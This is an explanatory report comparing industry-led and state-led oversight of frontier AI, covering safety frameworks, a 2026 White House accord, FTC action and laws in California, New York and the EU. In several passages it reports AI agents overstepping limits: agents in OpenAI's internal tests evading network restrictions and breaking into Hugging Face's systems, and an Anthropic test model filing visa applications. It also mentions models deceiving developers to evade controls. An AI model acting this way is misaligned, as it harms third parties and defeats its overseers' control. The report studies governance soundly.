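# Industry-led and state-led oversight of frontier AI, and the role of sector regulators

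## What oversight of frontier AI has to decide

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them and decide when other people can use them. Oversight constrains those decisions by settling who sets the conditions a model has to meet, who checks whether it meets them, and who can hold back its release. Some proposals leave all of this to the companies. Others give part of it to an industry body or licensed private inspectors, or require a government agency's permission before a release. Still others would rely on the authorities that already regulate medicines, vehicles, banks and power grids.

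### Which models count

An early definition comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which calls a foundation model a frontier model if it is highly capable and could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. If the definition required proof of danger, it would apply too late for many of the precautions the paper proposes, which come before anyone knows what a model can do.

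A regulator also needs a workable test for which models to cover. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the computing power used in training, and mentioned a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, perhaps more than any model had used at the time. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for law. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, so this threshold would miss them. Lawmakers can instead use benchmark scores or a government finding about a particular model, but then somebody has to judge capability rather than count operations.

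### The steps of a release

Developers often release a model in steps, with a decision before each one, a practice known as staged deployment. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). The steps now differ mostly in who gets access.

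A company's staff, and AI agents working for them, use a frontier model before any customer does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. Internal use can still harm outsiders. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up.

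Next, the developer gives access to selected partners, such as outside testers and perhaps a few trusted customers, who can look for faults before the public has the model. Under limited access, the developer admits more users but still restricts who may join or what they may do. General access opens the model to anyone, through a chatbot or an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. Some developers then publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy.

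Until the developer publishes the model's weights, it keeps the model on computers it controls and can update, restrict or withdraw it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of users because a fault found early does limited harm and the developer can switch off every running copy. After the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies other people have made.

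The reversible steps are less reversible than they look. Withdrawing a model does not undo what its users, or its own agents, have already done. A model's outputs can also help others reproduce its abilities. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Stanford researchers in 2023 used sample answers from an OpenAI model, and less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT on top of a smaller model. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer that means to stop at limited access therefore needs security good enough to prevent others from releasing the weights.

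### Three powers

Whoever oversees a release exercises some or all of three powers: writing the rule, checking compliance, and stopping the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check, and the authority to stop, and note that no structure now connects them. Companies build the models and decide whether to release them, while outside evaluators can examine the models and warn about risks.

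METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside body can examine a company closely without having the power to stop it. METR, an independent evaluator, got unusually deep access to Anthropic. It could share its broadest conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had been made. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. This was a serious check by the industry's standards, but it fell far short of a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

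The table gives the typical form of each position. Individual bills and proposals vary, most of all in the last column.

| Position | Who writes the rule | Who checks compliance | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | The company, and any outsider it invites | The company |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company, sometimes with public approval of the text | The company first, a public authority behind it | The company; the state punishes a breach and may have power to intervene |
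| Supervised industry body | The body, under a government agency | The body's own examiners | The body, through discipline of its members; the agency can overrule it |
| Licensed verifiers | Government sets the goals; verifiers may write the detailed tests | A private verifier that the developer hires | Depends on the law: a refusal may block release or only cost the developer a legal benefit |
| Government approval | A public agency | The agency, or a body acting for it | The agency, by withholding permission |
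| Sector regulators | Each authority, for its own field | Each authority, usually by examining a product or a use | Each authority, within its own field |

Voluntary commitments constrain companies the least. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that self-reporting is the only form of accountability under such commitments and that no institution can compel a laboratory to change, delay or withdraw a model. The state may still be involved. In September 2026, President Trump brokered a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

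In *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), enforced self-regulation means that firms write their own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state enforces them when the firm's own enforcement fails. The term also covers a looser arrangement in which no authority ratifies the rules, but the law punishes a company for breaking the ones it wrote. The usual model for a supervised industry body is FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency. Licensed verifiers belong to what the UN panel calls regulatory markets, where companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise. Government approval, the idea behind pre-release approval bills, can begin before the model exists. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe* (2024), the regulator approves a plan before training starts and later decides whether the developer may deploy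 the model in a specified setting.

Almost every row mixes private and public power, so "industry-led" and "state-led" are loose labels for who holds most of it, and they can mislead badly. Aircraft need government approval, yet the American regulator let Boeing check its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Private bodies can also do a regulator's work. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. This work later became a statutory function. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite both cases and suggest asking of any proposal who has the power to order a stop, and whether that person has enough information to use it.

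*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for deliberately combining state and private oversight, with private auditors working to public baseline standards. It argues that governments would struggle to do most of the checking, because the work takes deep specialist skill and long access to confidential material, while a purely private system could decay into "compliance theater". Whether this arrangement holds up depends on who appoints the auditors and who pays them, and the general case for combining state and private oversight does not settle either question.

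### Why ordinary regulation fits badly

Regulators usually know less than the firms they regulate, and the gap is unusually wide in frontier AI. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, and a Stanford index of transparency fell from 58 to 40. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic admits at the outset that the world cannot see what goes on inside these labs, and promises to place outside evaluators inside the company. A government must therefore get much of the information it needs to write a good rule from the companies that the rule will bind.

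Models also change within months, and keep changing after release. Anderljung and colleagues note that a finished model can gain new abilities when customers train it further on their own data, developers connect it to search engines or other tools, or users find better ways to prompt it. An approval based on today's evidence may therefore cover a rather different system by the end of the year. Checking also takes time. OpenAI's engineers had full access, yet they saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

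The same model can also be used in many sectors. It can draft a contract, advise a nurse and write software for a power company. A medicines authority can examine the medical use, but Anderljung and colleagues expect sector rules to leave some of the gravest risks uncovered, because people outside any regulated sector, including criminals, can also use a model's dangerous abilities. This is a reason to regulate the model itself in some way, in addition to sector rules, which Anderljung and colleagues call valuable.

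### The enforcement pyramid

Much of the debate over industry-led and state-led oversight goes back to an older question of whether a regulator should persuade or punish. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that it should do both, starting with persuasion. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when the firm resists and back down when it reforms.

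The middle layers let a regulator match the penalty to the offence. Suppose five offences rise in seriousness from A to E, and the law offers only two penalties, which the public thinks right for C and D. Offences A and B go unpunished because either penalty would seem outrageous, while a firm's gain from E may exceed the heaviest penalty. A regulator that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air has the same problem, because everyone knows it will hardly ever do so. Graduated penalties also remove the profit in stalling. If the penalty stays the same however long a firm negotiates, delay is often cheaper than compliance.

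One advantage of persuasion is that inspectors learn more. When Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, staff would take a friendly inspector aside and point to the problem that head office had refused to fix, while inspectors who arrived as tough enforcers learned little.

A second pyramid applies the same reasoning to a whole industry. It rises from self-regulation to enforced self-regulation, then to direct government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to rules with automatic punishment. On this view, voluntary commitments and government command are parts of one system, and the lower levels work because the state is visibly ready to escalate. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that removing the top of the pyramid makes self-regulation less likely to work.

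The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them, which fits the theory, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more. Regulators can also leave large powers unused for the wrong reason. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

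*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) raises two objections that bear directly on AI. When a risk is potentially catastrophic, escalating step by step may be the wrong response, and the regulator may have to start close to its toughest measures. Competition can also put much more pressure on a firm than its regulator does. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, Braithwaite (2005) argues that regulators should presume in favour of trying dialogue first, even for nuclear safety, unless there are compelling reasons not to. He would revoke the licence of an operator too incompetent to run a nuclear plant.

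For frontier models, the answer probably differs by step. The pyramid assumes repeated encounters, so that a regulator can respond next month to bad conduct this month. With hosted access, an authority could demand a fix, then restrict the model to a narrower group of users, then require its withdrawal. But a developer publishes a model's weights only once. A company that needs no licence to release a model also has none to lose, so somebody would have to create the sanction at the top of the pyramid before it could support the milder measures at the base.

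### What makes a precedent comparable

Researchers look to nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance for models of AI oversight, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents. Four properties help determine how useful any such industry is as a model.

One factor is the number of firms. If there are only five, a supervisor can know each of them well, and they can watch one another. They may also share an interest in good conduct. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American reactor accident, would damage every developer's reputation. It also describes a race for market share that works against this shared interest. Electricity companies with separate territories have much less reason to fear losing customers to a less careful company.

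Failures also have to be visible. A plane crash is obvious, but Baldwin and Black describe the opposite case in English sea fishing, where inspectors see a small share of landings, boats report their own catches, and the number of undetected offences is impossible to determine. Nobody can tell under such conditions whether enforcement works. Some AI failures are obvious too, but those of an agent that hides its tracks are hard to detect, as fishing offences are.

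A rule can have a pass mark only if the methods for measuring what it covers are mature enough. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. Kaplan's article shows that the disagreement is still basic. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

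The last property is how fast the technology changes. A medicine is the same molecule ten years after approval, so the results of a slow and expensive trial still apply. By contrast, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls the audit of an AI model before release a moving target.

An industry can resemble frontier AI in only some of these respects, so it may be a sound precedent for only one regulatory power. Aviation's certification of new aircraft relies on settled standards that AI lacks. Its duty to report accidents and near misses, and to share the reports across companies and authorities, should transfer more easily because it needs no agreed measure of capability, provided that the company notices the incident.

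## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

The lightest form of oversight lets each company set and publish its own conditions for releasing a model. One argument for relying on these commitments is that a developer's staff know how they trained a model and where it failed in testing, and can examine versions that customers never use. A public agency would have to get most of this information from the companies.

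Companies can also move quickly. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces the White House accord of September 2026 to a conversation at a state dinner the week before six companies signed it. The federal task force that President Trump set up afterwards has 120 days just to work out how the government should handle the technology. This comparison slightly overstates the companies' advantage in speed, since a page of principles is much easier to write than a statute. But a developer that discovers a new kind of fault can change its own testing rules within weeks.

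A company can also act on a suspicion without having to prove it to anyone, whereas a regulator would usually need evidence that could survive a challenge in court. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Supporters of self-regulation add that a visible failure hurts a company, because customers, staff and investors can leave. But a company suffers only if people notice the failure and trace it back, and even then much of the harm can fall on others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that a race between developers drives unsafe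 decisions whose consequences the American public bears. Self-interest is therefore a poor safeguard against rare disasters that would mostly hurt strangers, though it is a fairly good one against faults that annoy a company's own customers.

### How a safety framework works

The most developed kind of company rule is the safety framework, a published plan that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such plans and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

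A framework is a company's promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. To set a capability threshold, the company picks a way a model could contribute to a disaster, then describes the ability that would make this much more likely. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

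Companies test indirectly whether a model could help people build weapons, because letting people try would be unsafe. They ask the model questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe it for dangerous advice, and compare how well people plan a task with and without its help. A careful company treats a result somewhat below its threshold as a warning, because users may find ways to get more out of the model than the testers did.

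A model that reaches the threshold needs two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards limit what users can obtain, for example through classifiers, which are smaller models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Security safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, since anyone who has the weights can remove the deployment safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development, so this commitment covers internal use.

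When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it had not established that the model had reached its weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out. It therefore applied stricter safeguards, as a framework of this kind should require, including classifiers aimed at weapons content and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. But Anthropic had itself written the threshold, chosen the tests and judged the results, and earlier that month it had narrowed its security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.

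### The White House accord

Companies' frameworks differ. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI, is an attempt to set a common minimum. Six executives signed it with him on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

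Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
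2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and to make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

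The design resembles the way a large company checks its accounts. Its strength is that the controls apply during training, so the promise covers a model long before its release. But the four layers contain no equivalent of a capability threshold. They set out who should look for problems and who should be told about them, without specifying which findings would oblige a company to hold a model back. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies had already promised some of the measures or were taking them in some form.

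The signatories largely wrote the text. Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support, though administration officials helped shape the wording. Musk said afterwards that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That may overstate the outside scrutiny, because each company mostly assesses itself, with help from an auditor it hires.

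Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Microsoft is developing its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese developer signed the accord. A voluntary accord covers only the companies that sign it, which matters most if a company that did not sign takes the risk.

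Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, asked who would punish a company that ignored it, and noted that an audit will not stop an incident. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. On this view, the accord's force comes from the threat of stricter regulation, much as Ayres and Braithwaite argued about self-regulation in general. Trump weakened that threat on the day he signed the accord by promising that the government would not limit AI development.

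### The task force and its deadlines

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

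The task force acted before it had a charter. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that it took its first action after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, telling the whole industry to notify the government of incidents immediately and to fix them. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delay, but the task force's powers are undefined, so it is difficult to place this warning on any enforcement pyramid.

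The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which set its 120-day deadline at about mid-February 2027. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a reporting system meant to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

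The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six signatories and the White House published the schedule below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
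| End of December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The last commitment is less firm than the others. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

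The companies must hire an auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing an audit. Companies that miss a deadline face no penalty. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is also no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should monitor.

The order of the deadlines is also a problem. An auditor could start work a month before the company has to have any minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee is supposed to review compliance by the same day those standards are due. The first board meetings will probably have plans and appointments to review, but few results. The schedule does make some failures easy to see, because from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

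### How companies have kept earlier promises

The accord follows eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed scoring scheme based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did especially badly on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

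These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but said nothing publicly about it would still score zero, and there are decent security reasons for keeping such details private. The average of 53% therefore means that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, not that companies broke about half of them. This is a problem for an arrangement that relies on reputation. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

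In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified a capability at which it would pause development. A company that adopted the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall has little to do with the immaturity of the science. Low scores were still to be expected, because the criteria are demanding and some of the industries behind them have had decades to collect accident data.

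AI companies have only a short record of meeting or missing deadlines that carry no penalty. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. The delay was embarrassing for a few weeks and had no obvious effect on the company's releases.

### Promises under competitive pressure

A framework is easy for a company to follow until it requires a delay while a rival is about to release something better. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, OpenAI's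 requirements can now depend on the practices of its least careful serious competitor.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy to remove an unconditional promise to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with a model's capabilities. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

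There is a serious argument against a company promising to stop development regardless of what its competitors do. If only the most careful developer stops, the others carry on, and the public may end up with models from companies that take fewer precautions. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure is also worth less than an honest, weaker one. But this argument undermines the general case for voluntary commitments, because it depends on the premise that a company cannot be expected to accept a large competitive disadvantage alone. The same reasoning supports a rule that binds all the competitors at once.

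Developers have not always retreated from their commitments. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI's halted rollout in September 2026 presumably put it at some disadvantage. In both cases, the company could bear the burden and go on competing. These cases are reasonable evidence that developers will accept extra safeguards and short delays, but much weaker evidence that a developer would stop for a year.

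### When a broken promise breaks the law

A company can face legal action over a voluntary promise. American law bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces the ban. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Even if no law requires a company to test its models in a certain way, falsely telling customers that it does so can be illegal.

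Facebook's case shows how a company's voluntary statements can lead to legal duties backed by large fines. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about their privacy, and Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order that governed its later conduct. The agency then charged it with violating the order, and in 2019, seven years after the settlement, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

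The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent both companies civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the subpoenas ask for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The marketing materials matter because a deception case requires comparing what the company told people with what it knew and did.

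Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Subpoenas gather evidence for a possible case and do not establish that either company deceived anyone. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a similar theory, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws by misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

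Deception law is easiest to apply to specific claims. A court would struggle to decide whether a company's internal controls were "robust", the accord's word for them, but it could easily establish whether the company had hired an auditor by 31 December. The December schedule may therefore have given the FTC a firmer basis for enforcement than the accord did. Unusually, Ferguson both helps to lead the task force that follows up on the promises and chairs the FTC, which could punish a false one.

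That combination risks selective enforcement, because an agency with broad discretion can pressure a developer the government dislikes and leave a friendlier one alone. Anthropic told prospective investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi reads the administration's focus on the company as apparent confirmation.

The law also has gaps that matter for frontier models. It usually applies after a model's release, when the harm may already have happened. A company that openly weakens its framework before acting on the change has probably not misled anyone, so deception law would have done little about the revisions of 2025 and 2026. The FTC's power concerns consumers, but the victim of a rogue agent may be another company that never bought anything from the developer. The ban on unfair practices might cover more than the ban on deceptive ones,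 but it also depends on injury to consumers.

Companies can reduce their exposure by promising less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Checking for consistency would make commitments more honest, but the added caution could make them rarer and vaguer unless the law requires companies to publish a safety plan, as some state laws now do.

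## Laws that hold companies to their own safety plans

Deception law does little to constrain a company that makes no safety promises, so several governments have made such promises compulsory. The company still writes its own safety plan, but the law requires it to publish and follow the plan, and the state can punish a breach. This is the looser form of enforced self-regulation, in which no authority has to approve the plan.

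Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Trust but Verify*. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law can let them design their own precautions. It can also require them to disclose the evidence and give public bodies the power to check their claims. The evidence helps lawmakers write better rules later. A law also covers every developer above its threshold, including those that would not have signed a voluntary accord.

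Three laws show how much the details can differ.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a model that used more than 10^26 operations in training; the duty to have a safety plan applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same two thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 operations |
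| What they must publish | The safety plan, and a report with each new frontier model | The same two documents | A summary of the training data; signatories of the code of practice also publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
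| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

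### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten matters that a large developer's plan must address. They include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the plan every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

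Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. This gives California some information about a model before any customer has it. The law also protects employees in safety roles who report a serious danger or a violation.

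The fines are small relative to revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and negligible for one with $50 billion in revenue, which could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the European rules. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the law sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to do so.

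SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help explain how an agent can break into another company without triggering a report. A company must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, the company must report it only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

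The developer has to report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, by which time the thief may have had a copy for months. The law's employee protections use a wider definition that also counts damage to property. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Pho reports that Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the original.

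California Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation into the break-in in August, and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). His department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The reporting rule is meant to alert the state to dangerous incidents early, but the state had to learn of this one by other means.

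### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill than the one that will take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed a ban on large developers releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

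New York's amended RAISE Act is close to California's law. Both require the same safety plans and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is a modest improvement, since the state also adopted most of California's narrow definition of an incident.

The bigger difference is New York's new office, which can adopt rules to implement the law. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives and reviews reports. The New York office is part of a department that already supervises banks and insurers. That department has long experience of examining companies but little of testing AI models. The office could use its rules to specify what an adequate risk summary contains. It is less clear that it could require a particular level of safety, because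 the law requires companies to describe and follow their own approach.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three states' laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)). Other federal bills would leave stronger state laws in force. Nobody had formally introduced the draft act by early December.

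### The European Union's mixed method

The AI Act starts from general duties instead of a company's own plan. A company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks are risks from the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society across the EU. The Act does not specify which tests a company should run or how much risk is acceptable.

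A code of practice fills in some of that detail. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the AI companies, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, each company is expected to write a safety framework, set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. The code also defines "without undue delay" for incident reports. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

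Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way and persuade the Commission that its method is adequate.

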